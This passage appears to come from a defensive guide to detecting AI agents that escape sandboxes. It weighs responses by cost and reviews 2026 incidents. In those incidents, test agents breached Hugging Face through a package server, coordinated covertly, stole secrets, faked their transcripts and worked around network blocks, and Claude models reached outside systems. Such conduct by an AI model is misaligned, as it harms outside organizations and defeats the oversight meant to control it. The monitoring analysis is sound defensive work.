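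A missed alert of this kind usually does no harm, so it is easy to leave out of the calculation. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the US retailer Target, where security software raised alerts but the security team did not act on them in time.

### Choosing between logging, alerting, pausing and killing

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are intruders, but a detector is useless if nobody acts on its signals. The defender therefore has to decide which response each signal justifies.

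In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues distinguish the damage an attack does from the costs of responding to an alarm and running the detector (section *Cost Factors and Metrics*). In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) combine such costs with a detector's error rates to find its best setting.

A simple version of this approach compares the expected cost of each response:

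expected cost = (1 − *q*) × *H* + *q* × *L*

Here *q* is the probability that the session contains an escape, given the evidence so far. *H* is the loss the response causes if the session is harmless, and *L* is the total loss if the escape is real, including any damage the response fails to prevent. Only logging the event while waiting for more evidence also counts as a response. The best response has the lowest expected loss.

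The table applies this to invented costs in dollars. Pausing and killing both include an alert to an analyst.

| Response | *H* | *L* | *q* = 0.001% | *q* = 0.095% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log | 0 | 100,000 | **1** | 95 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Alert | 10 | 40,000 | 10 | **48** | 2,010 | 20,005 |
| Pause | 50 | 10,000 | 50 | 59 | **548** | 5,025 |
| Kill | 500 | 8,000 | 500 | 507 | 875 | **4,250** |

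The first probability is the base rate in the earlier example, so logging is enough for a session with no other evidence against it. The second is the precision of the detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate. A signal from that detector justifies an alert, because a small chance of preventing a large loss is worth ten minutes of an analyst's time. It doesn't justify killing the session, because a policy of doing so would stop about 1,050 harmless sessions for each real escape.

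A stronger response becomes worthwhile when the probability of a real escape reaches a threshold equal to the response's extra cost in a harmless session, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra loss it prevents in a real escape. For killing a session instead of pausing it, the threshold is 450 / (450 + 2,000), or 18 percent. If killing the session would destroy 5,000 dollars' worth of work, the threshold rises to 71 percent. A defender might therefore kill a short test in a disposable container on evidence that would justify only a pause during a database change.

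How the company responds to an alarm also affects how sensitive the detector should be. Suppose the company can use a stricter setting that catches only 70 percent of escapes but flags just 0.01 percent of harmless sessions. The next table shows the average daily saving in dollars compared with logging alone.

| Response | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alert | 4,700 | 4,190 |
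| Pause | 3,550 | 6,250 |
| Kill | −41,260 | 5,940 |

At these costs, the sensitive setting is better for alerts and the strict one is better for anything that stops the agent automatically. A company could use both, pausing a session at the strict threshold and sending an alert at the sensitive one. But the calculation is based on analysts taking every alert seriously. If they were so tired of false alarms that they dismissed nine out of ten real alerts, the sensitive setting would save only 570 dollars a day and take 1,000 dollars of their time.

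Real costs are harder to estimate than these. The loss from an escape could range from almost nothing to the theft of a company's customer data, and nobody knows the base rate precisely. Repeating the calculation with low and high estimates of the loss and the base rate shows whether the uncertainty changes the best response. If it does, a response that is easy to reverse is usually safer.

Pausing an agent is easier to reverse than killing it. Linux can freeze all the processes in a control group, which keeps their memory and open files available to an investigator, whereas killing them discards that evidence. A pause can still disrupt work, because network connections may time out and the agent's task waits until someone reviews the alert. If nobody is on duty overnight, a ten-minute pause can become a ten-hour one, so any estimate of the disruption should include the usual wait for review.

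Neither response is certain to stop an escape. In a delegated escape, for example, the new process keeps running after the agent's own processes stop. The defender may also need to cancel the agent's credentials or disconnect the machine from the network. These steps disrupt more people's work, so each needs its own estimate of *H* and *L*.

Blocking a single operation may not be enough either, because an agent can respond by trying another method, as the Codex example shows. If the goal is harmless, telling the agent about an approved way to download the file may prevent further alerts. If the goal looks dangerous, the defender should pause the whole session instead of blocking one command after another.

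## How real escapes in 2026 were noticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several warnings from the weeks before the breach. OpenAI's staff investigated some of them at the time, but the tests continued.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Most of the agents involved were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents found flaws in that server that gave them a route to the internet, and also used the server to leave messages for one another.

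The first recorded escape through the package server happened on 26 May, during earlier training runs. Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any response.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as both a message board and a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The staff may have mistaken the sweep for normal behavior, since the agents' task was to attack software.

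The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July and set off another alert. This time, responders found an unauthorized account and add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought up a rebuilt server with the known flaws blocked. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

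OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or understand why the communication mattered, although its responders had already found the board on 27 June. The company also deleted the messages after the outage, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk by OpenAI. News of the board apparently did not reach the people who could have kept the evaluation switched off. They approved repairs to a server when the larger problem was the agents' behaviour.

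At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after the Hugging Face breach had ended, a security tool detected unusual requests to a cloud identity system from accounts belonging to the package server. This alert finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine underneath the server's container. The secrets included credentials for the security tool's sensors, which is a good reason to store them where a compromised workload can't reach them.

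### How Hugging Face noticed and OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security telemetry, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. The agents first obtained data from one of the company's production machines early on Saturday, 11 July. Their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access, so detection took less than 58 hours.

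Hugging Face could have detected the intrusion sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, says that runtime monitoring and the central log system had both produced signals, but nobody had raised their severity or put them together early enough. An account published by SANS, a security training organization, and written by a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach, adds that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. A rule that adds up weak signals from one machine over several hours might have worked better than a threshold for each event.

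Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The companies had been in contact for three days before they compared the details that linked their cases.

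### The breaches that Anthropic found by looking

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing partner, had left a test environment connected to the internet. Three Claude models had accessed real organizations' systems during exercises that Anthropic had meant to be self-contained.

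Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organizations on 27 July. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one went unnoticed for about 12 to 16 weeks.

| Incident | Start | Signal | Who noticed | Delay |
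|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through OpenAI's package server | 26 May | Messages and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | Little or none |
| Agents took control of the server | 26 June | Port sweep | OpenAI's security tool | About a day |
| Agents reached the internet again after the repair | 8 July | Unusual identity requests | OpenAI's security tool | 11 days |
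| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Several weak signals combined | Hugging Face | Less than 58 hours |
| OpenAI linked that breach to its agents | 11 July | Matching credentials | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Claude models accessed three organizations' systems | April, for the earliest | Transcript review | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks, for the earliest |

The table gives the time until someone noticed, which can be much shorter than the time until someone stopped the activity. Staff noticed the first escape through the package server almost immediately, but 55 days passed before OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely.

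### Missing records and records that nobody used

An escape can be missed because no sensor recorded it or because nobody acted on the record. More sensors help only in the first case. The 2026 incidents include both cases, as well as some where the records were hard to read.

| Evidence | Available at the time? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Port-sweep alert at OpenAI | Yes | Staff investigated and let the run continue |
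| Runtime and log signals at Hugging Face | Yes | Nobody combined them early enough |
| Transcripts at Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic reviewed them after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Stolen secrets in Hugging Face's logs | Yes, but encoded | A simple search found only a quarter of them |
| Automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in OpenAI's evaluation | No | OpenAI added it after the breach |

In most of these cases the evidence existed, and the failure was in noticing it or acting on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

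OpenAI already had a monitor that read models' reasoning, but it had mainly covered internal coding agents, not research workloads. Anthropic's evaluations also ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Both companies had reduced safeguards in tests designed to bring out their models' most dangerous abilities. Removing a safeguard that blocks the model makes sense in such tests, because blocking would hide what the model can do. There is much less reason to remove a monitor that only records and alerts, since it doesn't hide the model's abilities.

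### Comparing transcripts, network records and host records

Transcripts, which contain a model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, were the most informative source in both companies' investigations because they often included the reason for an action. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the models wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done. It also gives no false-positive rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged every cyber evaluation would have raised an alert in time too.

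Transcripts can also be wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Some agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. They succeeded in parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed, always on a small scale.

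OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders read. Both statements could be true if the logs correctly stored the command the model requested but something else ran in the sandbox. A kernel record of program starts would then have shown the difference, unless the agent had also taken control of that kernel.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the outside review, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the later attack on its own systems and how it had handled the incident. The review therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of which alerts its staff received or what they did about them. Fortune asks in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) why the scope was so narrow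 and why OpenAI had not stopped the evaluation when it discovered the message board.

OpenAI's alert on 27 June came from network records, but these were poorly suited to working out which agent had done what. The agents' outside traffic came from the package server rather than their own sandboxes, and many workloads shared one credential for that server instead of using one per session.

The agents' network destinations also revealed little. According to noze, the agents passed commands through reputable public services, such as text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that in separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, had taken two unsanctioned actions, which included opening accounts with services that make a private machine reachable from the internet. The agents in those tests had open internet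 access and no explicit rules on how to use it, so a list of their connections could not have shown which ones were unauthorized.

Blocked connections may become a more useful warning sign as models become more persistent. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI says its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, whereas a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. A series of blocked attempts followed by a successful connection from the same session is therefore worth an alert, even though a single blocked attempt usually isn't.

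Host records, such as process starts and privilege changes, are harder to assess because the companies have published little about them. OpenAI's timeline lists no host-sensor alert for 9 July, when two agents separately gained administrator control of the virtual machine containing their sandboxes. OpenAI's plan to install more host sensors suggests that coverage was incomplete.

Investigators had to combine several of these sources. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used, and matched them with records from its own platform. The first AI models the company tried refused to analyze the logs because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware. Defenders who plan to use a model in an investigation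 should therefore test it on attack logs beforehand.

### What a process tree would have shown

At Hugging Face, process monitoring could have given a strong signal. The agents ran commands on 41 machines that normally read datasets and returned rows, so an unexpected shell there would have been suspicious. The agents also left a script running that checked for new commands every five seconds, and such a regular pattern of short-lived processes stands out on a machine with a narrow job. Elastic says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour in this intrusion, but it sells those rules and matched them to the attack afterwards, which is much easier than detecting it at the time.

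A process tree would not have shown the start of that breach. The agents first obtained data by getting the dataset software to return files it could already read, which created no new process. They ran their first command more than 11 hours later. A rule that monitors new processes would have been too late to protect the first credentials, but it could still have raised an alert about two days before the intrusion ended.

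At OpenAI, whether a sensor would have detected the escape depends on which machine it was on. The package server handled many of the agents' internet requests as ordinary work, without starting any new processes. The agents later ran commands on the server, which was a delegated escape. A sensor that followed only the harness's descendants would have missed it. A rule against unexpected shells on the package server could have caught it from 29 June, when the first add-on ran.

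The two cases in which agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox should have produced an attribute mismatch, the strongest signal in the earlier ranking. If the sensor had immediately sent an alert off the machine on 9 July, the alert would have come two days before the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's case is different because the process attributes probably stayed normal. The sandbox had an unintended internet connection, so the models did not have to break a restriction to use it. A simple test before each evaluation, in which a harmless program tries to contact an outside server, would have exposed the mistake.

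### The monitoring changes

OpenAI has announced changes to both its records and its response:

- a common minimum of identity, network and administrative logging across its research systems
- more sensors on individual machines, plus decoys and automatic tests of whether controls still work
- monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluation, with the goal of covering every workload that gives a model tools
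- a tool that can quickly stop all runs of a particular agent or evaluation

The most important change may be a time limit on responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its reasoning monitor finds something concerning. It expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents began reading the 956 secrets at 14:43.

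It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June. The responders understood fairly well what the agents were doing, but the on-call staff did not think it justified stopping the run. Someone who regards an agent's behaviour as a normal part of a cyber evaluation could still dismiss the alert as false. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorized communication between agents. The list addresses the problem more directly, because staff would not have to decide during an incident whether a message board matters.

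Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The July breach took place mostly over a weekend. The change helps only if the system rates a signal as serious, and in July it didn't do that soon enough.

Decoys could help with that problem, since even one use of a fake credential is strong evidence. The SANS account recommends using them widely and argues that agents can't easily tell them from real systems. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent found 14 exposed user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, checked that the accounts worked and shared them with other agents. If one had been a decoy, that check could have raised an alert the day before the breach.

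### How typical these cases are

Anthropic's review provides a rough base rate, which is otherwise very hard to find. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that 6 of 141,006 evaluation runs involved unauthorized access to an outside organization, or about one in 23,500. If a detector caught 95 percent of such runs and flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, about 0.4 percent of the runs it flagged would involve unauthorized access.

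The rate at OpenAI was far higher, at least 0.7 percent. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments and that about 700 joined the attack. At that rate, the same detector would have had a precision of at least 40 percent. The 700 agents used the same server and told one another what they had found, so they were not independent cases. After one confirmed escape, a defender should lower the alert threshold for every session that shares a server, credential or task with the escaped agent.

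No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), and some of these may be impossible. They made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A session that has been stuck for a long time on a task with no known solution probably deserves closer monitoring than one making steady progress.

Neither base rate applies to everyday coding, because all these incidents came from training or testing, often with safeguards reduced, and many of the agents had been told to attack something. After the breach, OpenAI found in an experiment that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions from its public products.

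The known cases are also not a random sample of escapes, because someone had to notice each one and a company had to disclose it. Escapes that cause an outage or affect another organization are more likely to be noticed and disclosed than a change that disrupts nothing on a developer's laptop. Anthropic's review looked for internet access, so it could have missed escapes that stayed within a local network. The table probably also understates how long escapes typically go undetected, because it can't include those that nobody has found yet.
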